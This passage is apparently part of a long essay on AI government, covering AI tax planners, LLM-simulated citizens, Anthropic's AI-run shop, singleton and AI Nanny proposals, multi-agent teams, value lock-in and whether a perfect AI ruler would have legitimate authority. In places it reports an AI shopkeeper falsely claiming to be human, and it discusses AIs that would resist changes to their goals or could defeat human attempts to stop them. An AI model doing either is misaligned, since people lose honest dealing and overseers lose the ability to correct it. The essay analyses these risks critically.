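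The researchers then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule shares money roughly according to what players returned last time until the pool is nearly full, and then shares it more equally. It earned players about as much as the AI did. A retrained AI later earned players somewhat more, though less equally, but they still clearly preferred the simple rule, which they considered fairer and easier to understand. The comparison slightly favoured the simple rule, because players under it had read an explanation of how it worked, while the others had read only that the manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible. Even so, people got most of the benefit of the AI's skill without having an AI in charge. Koster and colleagues hope to inform human policymakers in this way without replacing them.

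### Language models as the public

Training a planner on thousands of paid players takes a long time, so some researchers now use language models to play the public. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) had a small language model play a hundred American workers, with skills based on census data and characters such as a teacher or an entrepreneur who resents taxes. The same model played the tax planner. *TaxAgent* (2025) takes a similar approach.

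Karten and colleagues claim in their summary that the planner improved on the Saez formula, but their detailed results favour Saez. Using the seven American tax brackets, the planner raised the welfare score 93 per cent above its level under current US rates. The schedule that the researchers used as a substitute for the formula raised it by 114 per cent, but they found that schedule by adjusting the planner's own solution through trial and error.

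The planner also did better when it had to wait longer between tax changes. When it could change taxes every 8 or 16 steps, before the workers had finished adapting, it reached less than 65 per cent of the best possible score. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90 per cent. In a separate test with only three workers, who could elect one another as planner, two kept voting each other into office and left the third about 25 per cent worse off.

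Whether these results apply to a real country depends on how closely the simulated public resembles real people. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, give reasons to doubt that resemblance. They put 100 AI agents in a simulated town, based on a district of Pokhara in Nepal, where the agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. When the number of tourists rose twelvefold, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its previous level, but wages hardly moved, and the agents changed only about 0.3 per cent of nearly 4,000 menu prices. In another test, 20 agents were each given 5,000 rupees. About two weeks later they had spent 3 or 4 per cent of it, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. A planner trained on this town would predict that giving people cash does almost nothing for local shops.

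When Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model with a different one, every outcome they measured changed, so a policy's apparent success could depend on which model played the public. Both models were fairly small, and the town started with fixed menus that agents had to make an effort to change, so a stronger model might behave more like a person. But that would need to be checked against real people, as Koster and colleagues did. *EconGym* (2025) points to a related weakness: earlier simulations, including the AI Economist, cover such narrow parts of an economy that what an AI learns in one is hard to apply elsewhere.

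### An AI shopkeeper

In spring 2025 an AI ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company ran with Andon Labs, an AI safety firm. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, a version of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose what to sell, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and answered customers' messages. People from Andon Labs stocked the shop.

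Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused orders for harmful items. It was much worse at making money:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to bear the request in mind.
- It told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.
- Staff took to ordering cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, and it sold them for less than it had paid.
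- It raised a price because of high demand only once, and went on charging $3 for a drink that was free from the staff fridge next to it.
- People talked it into discounts and even free goods. It announced an end to discount codes after a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for one, then brought them back within days.

The shop lost money. For about a day, Claudius claimed to be a person and told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When customers questioned this, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic doesn't fully understand what caused this or how Claudius recovered. The company concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", but thought better tools and models could fix most of the mistakes.

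Anthropic published its second *Project Vend* report in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, newer models and tools had made the business profitable, although it still ran into legal problems and customers could still manipulate it. AllMind's summary of *Project Vend* lists the changes, which included a customer database, a better view of the stock, and a second AI as chief executive. Because so much changed at once, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. A similar machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* did badly because people there quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

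By April 2026 Andon Labs had opened a larger experiment, Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an AI called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna's buying has been uneven, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) shows.

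Reports of the shop's finances conflict. Axel Backlund, one of Andon's founders, told Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, that Luna was making a profit. But *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* puts the shop's total revenue to date at $2,000. That would hardly cover a San Francisco shop assistant's wages for a month, let alone the rent, so the claim of a profit needs explaining. The same article quotes Backlund saying that Luna can do each task individually but may lack "something more strategic".

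Andon also opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona's first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and when the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested using an oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. This is a small example of the knowledge problem, since the baristas knew what the kitchen could do and Mona apparently lacked that information until they objected.

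AI agents can complete some business without supervision. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold belongings on employees' behalf and agreed prices without checking with them. But trading one item is a short task with a clear end, while running a shop involves remembering last week's mistake and noticing that something is missing from the records. The shops in San Francisco and Stockholm still relied on people every day for physical work and sometimes for common sense. Claudius made its worst mistakes while running on a model that is now long outdated, so they are poor evidence of what AI can do now. But the over-ordering happened in 2026, and the agents in Regmi and colleagues' town, like Claudius, seldom changed a price.

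### What the games leave out

The AI planners in the games did better than the AI shopkeepers, partly because they had trained for one narrow job and partly because the games were easier to govern. Every coin appeared in the records, so workers couldn't hide income from the planner. Payments went through automatically, with no need for inspectors and no finance ministry to delay them. The AI Economist could also compare billions of tax designs, whereas a country can't rerun the same year under different taxes. By the time a reform's effects are clear, an election or a recession may have changed other conditions.

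The fixed objective also helped the AI. Scoring well on equality multiplied by productivity doesn't show that a society should want to maximise that product, or how much of either it should give up for clean air. Democratic AI avoids choosing the objective in advance, but its voters only had to choose between two ways of dividing a small sum. Voting on a national budget would involve thousands of choices, and many voters would have to decide without first experiencing the alternatives.

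People may also behave differently when the stakes are real. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know an AI is learning from them may try to influence what it learns. For instance, a company that expected the AI to track its layoffs after a tax rise might lay off more workers than it needed to, so that the AI would learn to keep the tax low. Claudius's customers did something similar for fun, even though they could gain only discounts.

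Defenders of AI government can fairly reply that human officials would fail these tests too. Ministers misjudge how people will respond to a tax, and shopkeepers buy too much stock. New finance ministers don't have to prove that they can beat the Saez formula. The capability condition requires only that an AI do better than people, and the human referees lost the one direct contest described here. Anthropic makes a similar point about business, where an AI need not be perfect for firms to adopt it and in some cases need only match people at a lower cost.

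This is a good answer to anyone who rejects AI government because of a few silly orders, but it doesn't show that an AI would govern better. The referees who lost to the AI were paid volunteers with an hour's training, while a treasury has experienced staff and decades of records. A more informative test would be to give an AI and a real tax office the same problem, such as predicting the revenue from next year's tax rates, and compare their answers with what happened.

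Even if the AI made fewer mistakes than human officials, its mistakes might do more damage. Officials tend to make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice them. Anthropic worries that AI agents based on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons, with effects that spread through an economy. When Claudius claimed to be a man in a blazer, the error affected one office shop for a day. If the same model had been running the treasury, the police and the courts, there might have been no other institution able to correct it.

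## One ruling agent or many cooperating systems

A country could avoid depending on one AI by giving the treasury, the police and the courts to different systems, but those systems might interfere with one another. Several writers have made relevant proposals, which are hard to compare because each would centralise something different.

### What four proposals would centralise

*Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) imagined a superintelligent AI called the *Sysop*, which would act as an "operating system" for all the matter in the Solar System. People could ask it for almost anything, but it would refuse to kill someone, give anybody more than their share of resources, or upload a person into a computer against their will. Even someone who hated being governed might hardly notice it, because he could do as he liked with his own property. If he tried to turn that property into a laser aimed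 at his neighbour's house, the Sysop would stop him and return an error message. It would centralise the enforcement of a few basic rules and leave most other decisions to individuals.

Yudkowsky wants only one Sysop because of a problem he saw in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most people are software minds living in many separate communities called polises. He asks why the polises stay at peace. If every new superintelligent AI founded its own polis, most might be good, but sooner or later somebody would build an aggressor. For example, if each AI had a one per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among a hundred would be about 63 per cent. Perfect defences would not be enough, because they would also protect a polis whose rulers tortured its inhabitants. A Sysop underneath all the polises could prevent both the aggression and the torture.

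He didn't regard the matter as settled, and wrote that a friendly AI would have to set up several independent civilisations if it turned out that no single entity can be trusted with power. The idea met resistance at once. When a mailing list member asked what could be stable apart from a Sysop or total death, Anders Sandberg (2001) answered in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, "Stable states are dead states."

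*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic whose citizens elect its leaders.

A singleton could exist without a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour anyone else who follows it. Once enough people have adopted the code and can spot those who break it, everyone else does better by joining. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour, the result is a singleton made entirely of enforced norms. Banks's Minds keep one another in order in roughly this way, though the Culture has rivals and so isn't a singleton. According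 to the EA Forum's entry on the term, humanity would also have to behave roughly like a coherent agent. That requirement concerns only how humanity behaves, so meeting it doesn't take a single mind or any AI.

A centralised AI government need not be a singleton. An AI that ruled all of France would not be one, because other countries could still threaten it.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an *AI Nanny* that would be more intrusive than the Sysop but temporary. Goertzel calls it mildly superhuman, though he compares its advantage over us to our advantage over apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems, control a vast number of robots, and stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work. Within 200 years it would have to hand over to a more intelligent AI. Meanwhile, humanity could work out how to bring about a good *Singularity*,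 the transformation that Goertzel expects from AI far beyond the human level. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would delay the Singularity forever.

Goertzel argues that technology keeps reducing the money and skill needed to do enormous damage, while governments react too slowly to prevent it. He also thinks a nanny would be easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. If they are right, the nanny wouldn't give people more time to solve those problems, because people would have to solve them before switching it on. Goertzel would reply that the nanny, unlike a friendly superintelligence, never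 has to preserve its goals while rewriting itself. But he admits that nobody can specify its goals precisely. He would tell it to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood them, and he concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

The nanny would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would predict this opposition without holding a vote, so the public would have no actual veto. Since the nanny would also resist changes to its goals, it would in effect make these decisions for up to two centuries without the public being able to remove it.

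K. Eric Drexler rejected the idea of a single ruling mind in favour of *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that perform tasks and could together automate human work quite thoroughly. One system might forecast tax revenue while another designs bridges. Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence have typically imagined a mind that rationally pursues goals. Some of the systems he proposes could be agents, but in a talk recorded in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "agents are not central, they are products."

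In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted current AI quite well, though language models had turned out very different from anything he expected. He was assessing his own model, and the AI shopkeepers show that some customers do want an agent with an open-ended goal such as making a profit. His model also doesn't specify who controls the services. If several ministries shared one platform of AI services, whoever ran it could become a central authority even if no AI on it was trying to rule.

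### The case for one authority

Suppose one AI runs a country's hospitals and another runs its treasury. The hospital system starts recruiting ten thousand nurses in the same month that the treasury system freezes public pay. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but together they mean that few nurses will apply. A single authority could choose between hiring and saving, and stick to its choice.

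Bostrom is concerned with far more dangerous conflicts. Two powers may both prefer disarmament to an arms race, yet each keeps building weapons because it can't be sure the other will stop. Putting an AI in charge of each side would not necessarily help, since both AIs would face the same problem. An agency above them could enforce an agreement. Bostrom thinks a singleton could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, or stop one state from using a technological lead to harm everyone else.

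Another advantage of a single authority is that people would know whom to blame. If separate systems ran a hospital and the power grid, and patients died in a power cut, the hospital system might have relied on the grid system's forecast, and the grid system on the hospital's estimate of how much power it needed. Investigators might find that each had behaved reasonably, leaving neither clearly responsible for the deaths.

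These are good reasons for central authority, but they don't show that one AI should hold it. A human cabinet could settle the dispute over nurses. A treaty with inspectors could restrain an arms race if all the powers submitted to it. A minister can take the blame for a department whose staff disagree with one another, and she has the advantage that voters can dismiss her.

### The case against it

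The obvious danger of a single authority is that it may be a bad one. Bostrom, who thinks a singleton more likely than not in the long run, points out that when it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. He lists several ways the outside world limits the damage when a single country is badly governed. Competitors overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions gradually reach it, and its citizens can see a better way of life next door. A singleton has no outside world to limit the damage. A good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, as Bostrom suggests, but a bad one would have less reason to.

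Yudkowsky and Goertzel both argue that we fear concentrated power because we are used to human rulers. In their view, the tendency to abuse power is part of human psychology, and a mind without our evolutionary history need not have it. This resolves the worry about corruption, provided the builders succeed in giving the AI the aims they intended, but even an incorruptible AI could make honest mistakes.

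Rival systems are useful for catching such mistakes. Suppose an AI wrongly rejects one pension claim in ten. If three such systems decide every claim by majority vote and make their errors independently, the error rate falls to 2.8 per cent. If they always make the same errors, it stays at 10 per cent, so paying for the two extra systems brings no improvement.

The loss of local adaptation is a weaker objection to an AI than it was to a human planner, because one AI could apply different policies in a fishing village and a city if it knew enough about both. Independent experiments would be harder to replace. When regions choose their own school policies, a region that fails can copy a neighbour that did better. A central AI could also test different policies in different places, but it would choose which ones to test and judge the results itself.

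Whether one AI is safer than a hundred therefore depends on what happens after one goes wrong. In Yudkowsky's pack-of-cards example, with the same one per cent risk for each AI, a sole ruler would probably be fine, but nobody could stop a bad one. Among a hundred AIs there would probably be at least one aggressor, facing up to ninety-nine others. Yudkowsky assumes it would overrun everyone who lacked impregnable defences. If the others could reliably stop it by jointly enforcing a rule against aggression, they might well count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The two sides would then agree that the world needs central enforcement of that rule and disagree only about whether a single AI should provide it.

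### When three consistent systems contradict themselves

A group can hold contradictory views even if none of its members does. In a 2002 paper, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, which they call the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose a law requires an emergency tax if revenue will fall next year (*p*) and pension costs will rise (*q*). Three AI systems vote on each forecast and on whether both will come true.

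| | Revenue will fall (*p*) | Pension costs will rise (*q*) | Both (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System B | Yes | No | No |
| System C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each system's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The government would officially expect revenue to fall and pension costs to rise, yet deny that both will happen. In court, one taxpayer could use the first two votes to show that the tax is due, and another could use the third to show that it isn't.

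This contradiction need not be rare. If the three systems formed their views on *p* and *q* at random, 6 of the 64 possible combinations would produce it, or about 9 per cent. As the number of systems grows, the figure approaches 25 per cent. Real systems would agree much more often because they would look at the same evidence, but a government makes so many connected decisions that contradictions could still arise.

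List and Pettit proved that any voting rule that avoids the problem violates at least one of four reasonable requirements. The rule should work for any combination of consistent views, count every voter equally, treat every proposition the same way, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

The government could have the systems vote only on the two forecasts and then deduce the rest. It would levy the tax, even though two of the three systems believe the legal condition isn't met. This procedure also gives a system that opposes the tax a reason to misreport its beliefs. System B, which believes *p*, could block the tax by voting against both *p* and *q*.

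Alternatively, the systems could vote only on whether both things will happen. There would be no tax, but the government would have no official revenue forecast, which other departments need to plan. Another option is to require more than two-thirds of the votes. With three systems that means unanimity, which prevents the contradiction but in this case leaves the government with no view on anything.

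The government could also let System A decide. Its policies would then be as consistent as System A, but they would also contain all of System A's mistakes. Systems B and C would only give advice, which System A could ignore.

List and Pettit conclude in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a group can be a genuine agent if it is willing to hold some views that most of its members reject. So several AI systems could meet the unity condition without merging, as long as they had a suitable procedure. But the government's position may be hard to explain, since most of the systems could support each reason for the tax while only one in three thought the tax was due.

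A single AI isn't guaranteed to be consistent either. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper announced that it was ending its discount codes, then brought them back within days, even though it wasn't sharing decisions with another system.

### Teams of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues made the most systematic comparison so far of AI agents working alone and together. They tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each arrangement of agents had the same tools and the same overall computing budget, so that a team could not win simply by doing more work.

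Some teams had a coordinator that divided up the task, checked progress and combined the results. In others the agents conferred as equals. In a further arrangement they worked separately, and a program joined their answers together without comparing them. (Teams that combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents used the most resources and never came out best overall on a task in which teams beat a single agent.)

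| Task | One agent's success rate | With a coordinator | Conferring as equals | Working separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

The last three columns show the change relative to one agent, so the coordinator's 81 per cent gain in financial analysis means success rose from about 35 to 63 per cent. On a sixth group of tasks, which included system administration, separate agents did 2 per cent better than one agent, while coordinated teams did 19 per cent worse. Across all tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent on average, but results varied widely.

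The financial tasks suited teams because the agents could divide them. One agent read regulatory news, another went through company filings, a third assessed operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In the video game *Minecraft*, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team used up its budget on messages after assigning one agent to look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

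Some government work resembles the financial tasks. Separate systems could estimate what schools, roads and pensions will cost, and a coordinator could add up the estimates. Drafting a tax law may be more like crafting the wall, because changing one clause affects the next. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a government would want different arrangements for different jobs.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Stronger models now exist than the best ones in their main experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and better models will pass that mark on more tasks. As AI improves, one agent may therefore be enough for much of the work that now benefits from a team. The formula behind this finding explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, but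 it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases held back to test it.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold among agents working separately but only 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These numbers estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, so they are weaker evidence for central control than they appear. When the researchers counted failed tasks, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The growth in errors also didn't predict performance once they took other features of the teams into account. Checking by a coordinator probably does help, since agents working separately came last on five of the six tasks, but the benefit is much smaller than a factor of 17.

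Larger teams also need more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each had the least text to process when about eight worked together. With more agents, coordination cancelled out the reduction in text. The finding concerns only how much text each agent processed, so it doesn't show that eight agents built the best applications.

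All the agents in these experiments were trying to complete the same task. A hospital system and a treasury system would have different objectives, and their bargaining might go much worse than a shared search through company accounts. The experiments therefore help show whether dividing the work helps an AI government administer well, but they provide little evidence about whether its parts would keep following a common policy.

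### Are copies of one model one agent?

A government might hope to get the benefits of both arrangements by running thousands of copies of the same model. The copies would share the same training and general dispositions, so one might expect them to cooperate as easily as a person's two hands.

But an agent's beliefs, aims and actions have to fit together, and identical copies can differ in all three. A copy given the hospital's records and told to shorten waiting lists will soon have different aims from one given the national accounts and told to reduce the deficit. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, each team ran on a single model, but the members still duplicated 40 to 50 per cent of the subtasks. They also cite earlier work in which agents' views of their situation overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions. In the LLM Economist simulation, two workers played by the same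 model kept electing each other and left a third worse off.

Copies that shared their memories, worked from one set of aims and accepted a common way of settling disputes would have a much better claim to be one agent. How unified they were would depend partly on how often they shared what they had learned. They would be rather like parts of a single mind if they did so every second, but more like ambassadors from the same government if they did so once a year.

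Copies are also poor at checking one another. If the original model misunderstands a clause in the pension law, all the copies are likely to misunderstand it in the same way, and a vote among them will confirm the mistake. Because copies tend to make the same judgments, they would fall into the discursive dilemma less often than systems built by different developers. A government using copies could still have both poor coordination and shared blind spots. It would need a system with different training to get a useful second opinion, and the two systems might then disagree on other matters too.

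### How long an AI-run order could last

Human governments change partly because rulers die and their successors may want something else, and partly because the officials who carry out a ruler's orders have opinions of their own. In their 2022 paper *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the relevant work at least as well as people, would make it possible to remove these causes of change.

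They begin with the institution's aims, which it could store digitally in great detail and protect with error correction. Suppose it keeps three copies of a text, and each letter in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted in any year. A computer compares the copies every year and, wherever one differs from the other two, restores the majority's version. The repair can fail for a given letter only if it is corrupted in at least two copies in the same year, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. More copies would make failure even rarer. The institution could also store an AI that understands the aims, and start a fresh copy whenever a new situation made the text hard to interpret.

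It would then need staff who stayed faithful to those aims. AI staff wouldn't have to grow old, and the institution could compare them with their stored originals and reset any that had drifted. Finally, it would need protection from outsiders. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

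This argument concerns what would be possible, and it rests on large assumptions. AGI has to be feasible. Its builders have to be able to give it the aims they intend and to tell whether they have succeeded, which nobody can yet do reliably. Somebody with enough power has to want the institution to be permanent, and it has to be safe from destruction by outside forces, such as a natural disaster or an alien civilisation. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion on different grounds, that a singleton might last for ever if surveillance and mind control allowed it to suppress every internal challenge.

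Storing aims is the most convincing step, but perfect storage also preserves mistakes. In Williamson's story, Sledge made the humanoids' instructions impossible to change and later found that they were bad. A stored AI adviser would help with situations the founders hadn't foreseen, but if it shared their errors, it would keep giving the answers they would have given.

Lock-in doesn't require a single ruling agent either. Many systems could monitor one another and correct any that departed from the stored aims, which would probably preserve those aims more reliably than one machine could. This should worry people who favour distributed systems because they are easier to reform. Such a network could make change almost impossible, although a network of AIs with different aims might keep a society open to it.

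### The first AGI project as a world government

A single authority could also arise without anyone deciding that the world needed one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

The argument assumes that the project can make its AI follow its intentions. The project then has to decide which rules the AI will follow and who may change them, and the obvious choice is to give its own governing board final authority. If AGI then quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the project may gain an overwhelming lead. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm its rivals without bloodshed. For a time, the project would decide whether to share its power.

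How likely this is depends mostly on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much outside help the project needs. Others might be able to stop the project if competitors were only a few months behind, or if it had to buy its chips from a country that could refuse to sell them. Forethought doesn't claim to know how fast AI would improve. It thinks a private company is less likely to end up ruling the world than a project run by governments, because the company's own government could monitor it and take it over. A group of governments would be the hardest for outsiders to restrain, especially if its members controlled the whole chip supply chain.

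Forethought nevertheless thinks the prospect of world government is a reason for several democracies to run the project together, since each could then resist if another became authoritarian. It stresses that other considerations might outweigh this. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because if votes depended on population, a country might seize control by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

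In this scenario, the board members could remain the real rulers while the AI carried out their decisions. The arrangement would become a centralised AI government if the members let the AI make the main decisions, or if they kept approving proposals they no longer understood. Either could happen with the AI's right to rule still unsettled.

Forethought also wants the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, because by then people would know more about how to govern a world with AGI. The members would therefore have to avoid giving the AI aims that it would defend against revision. Otherwise, when the agreement expired, the board might no longer have the power to negotiate a new one.

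## Whether a perfect AI ruler would have the right to rule

Most of the dangers described so far come from AIs that make mistakes, pursue the wrong aims or fall under the wrong people's control. Some objections to AI government would apply even to an AI with none of these problems.

Imagine a country ruled by an AI that is wiser and better-intentioned than any official. It decides to close the maternity ward in a small town. The ward delivers about 300 babies a year, and moving the births to a larger hospital forty kilometres away would save a life every few years. The AI is right about this, and it has weighed the longer drive and the town's attachment to the ward as fairly as anyone could. The residents have voted to keep the ward, and some of the midwives are willing to go on running it. The AI has made the better decision, but it doesn't follow that the residents have a duty to obey.

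### What an AI politician would replace

Whether government by a perfect AI would lack anything depends on why democracy is valuable. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* compares several proposals for AI leadership. Each would improve on human politicians in some way but give up something many people value.

| Proposal | What it might improve | What it might give up |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots stand for election | Representatives would be tireless, well informed and hard to bribe | The persuasion and judgment that the job requires |
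| Every citizen has a personal bot, and the bots negotiate the laws | Laws would reflect everyone's views in detail | Professional expertise and public debate |
| A computer infers what people want from their data | The government would have a fuller, more current picture than votes provide | Public debate, in which people can change their minds |
| An AI follows its own judgment about justice and the common good | Decisions would be better | Human control of politics |

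Developers have already tried chatbot politicians. One named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and New Zealand had a similar project called SAM. The idea of personal bots comes from the physicist César Hidalgo, and the idea of government by data comes from Jamie Susskind's book *Future Politics*.

These systems could disagree about the ward. The residents' personal bots would argue for keeping it, but the data might support closing it if most pregnant women in the town already went to the larger hospital. Lechterman warns that such data can mislead, because people's behaviour often reflects their weaknesses more than their values. For example, someone who reads bad news until two in the morning may not want more of it.

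The AI that closes the ward belongs in the last row of the table. Lechterman calls it an *algocrat*, a much narrower idea than Danaher's algocracy. An algocrat would know what people want but could disregard preferences that rest on hatred or confusion.

Lechterman uses the algocrat to test the usual justifications of democracy. Some philosophers value democracy only for its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. He argues that they would have to consider it a moral obligation to hand power to an AI that reliably achieved better results. Others value democracy because unequal power marks some people as inferior. This seems a better reason to keep democracy, but the algocrat is not a member of society and claims no privileges. All citizens would be equally powerless under it, so its rule need not create a social hierarchy.

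Another justification is that democracy lets people see their society as their own work. The residents might feel like strangers in a town that someone else ran perfectly. Lechterman isn't sure how much this matters, and suspects that many people would give up this sense of authorship for a large reduction in injustice. The sense is also a matter of degree, since one voter among millions has little reason to consider a national law her own work, though she can at least join the campaign to change it.

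### The case for obeying

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz calls his account of authority the *service conception*. Its first condition, the *normal justification thesis*, is that people act more fully on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by relying on their own judgment. Its second, the *independence condition*, is that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself. An AI might choose people's spouses better than they would, but most people would say the choice should be their own.

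Raz also holds that an authority's instructions should replace a person's own judgment, not just add to it. Suppose an AI answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 80 correctly. If you follow the AI only when you agree with it, you give your own answer every time and still get 80 right. You benefit from its better judgment only if you also follow it when you think it is wrong.

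The case for closing the ward is therefore strong. The residents already have reason to want safe births, and the AI knows better than they do how to achieve them. Raz's theory doesn't require them to adopt the AI's aims or admire its intelligence. It also gives rulers less authority than it seems to, because an authority has to pass the test on each subject and for each person. An experienced midwife might know more than the AI about handling a particular birth, and the AI would then have no authority over her on that point.

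Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the theory can't explain why a democratic decision might deserve compliance for reasons other than its results. If a town votes 52 to 48 to build a school on the worse of two sites, many people would say the minority should accept the result because everyone had an equal vote. The normal justification thesis gives the minority no such reason. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also argues that the thesis is the wrong test of whether a democratic authority is legitimate.

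A defender of Raz could answer that some public decisions fall under the independence condition, because it is more important for people to make them together than to make them perfectly. This is plausible for the ward, which is part of the town's life, but much less so for the load a bridge can carry. If the condition covers most political decisions, however, the AI would have authority only over technical questions and would hardly be ruling the society.

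### Experts and bosses

Estlund's objection is aimed at the inference from knowledge to power. Danaher sets out the argument that worries him as follows:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, however people arrive at them, and a procedure's legitimacy depends on whether it produces the better ones.
2. Some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
3. If so, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power.
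4. Therefore, power should go to those who know best.

If a perfect AI replaces the experts, step 2 is true by assumption. Estlund rejects step 3. A doctor may be right that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to confiscate your cigarettes. In his view, coercive power over people is permissible only if it has a justification that they can understand and could not reasonably reject.

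In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar distinction when it allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, in sentencing. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and said the program could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost reads this as an implicit application of Estlund's point. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who were given very little information. But even if it had predicted better than judges, that would not have given it the right to decide who goes to prison.

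The independence condition can explain the doctor example, so the example is less damaging to Raz than it first appears. People are largely entitled to decide what to do to their own lungs. The ward is different because it has to be either open or closed for everyone, and some babies will die if the residents get their way. Somebody has to decide, and although expertise alone doesn't confer authority, that is no reason to prefer a less expert decision-maker.

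Estlund's demand for an acceptable justification is harder to meet. Danaher reports that Estlund thinks people can reasonably reject rule by a supposedly wise elite because they are suspicious of it. We know the imaginary AI is perfect because the thought experiment stipulates it, but the residents have no such guarantee. They see a very capable machine closing their ward and assuring them that it is right, and a bad AI would give the same assurance. So they may be reasonable to reject its authority, even though they are mistaken about the AI.

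### A kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster even if we stayed lucky for ever. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which freedom depends on non-domination. Sparrow's argument has five steps.

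1. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. It doesn't have to use this power.
2. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves understand those interests. Kindness isn't enough. People must be able to contest a decision and, in the last resort, stop it.
3. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to stop it.
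4. Only its own goodwill would therefore restrain it.
5. It would dominate us even if it never interfered, and people who live under domination are not free.

Step 3 comes from writers who worry about superintelligence, and Sparrow calls it "an article of faith" among them. Step 3 doesn't follow from the AI's wisdom, because an AI wiser than every official still couldn't close the ward if the police took orders from somebody else. It would dominate the residents only if it also had power that they could not check.

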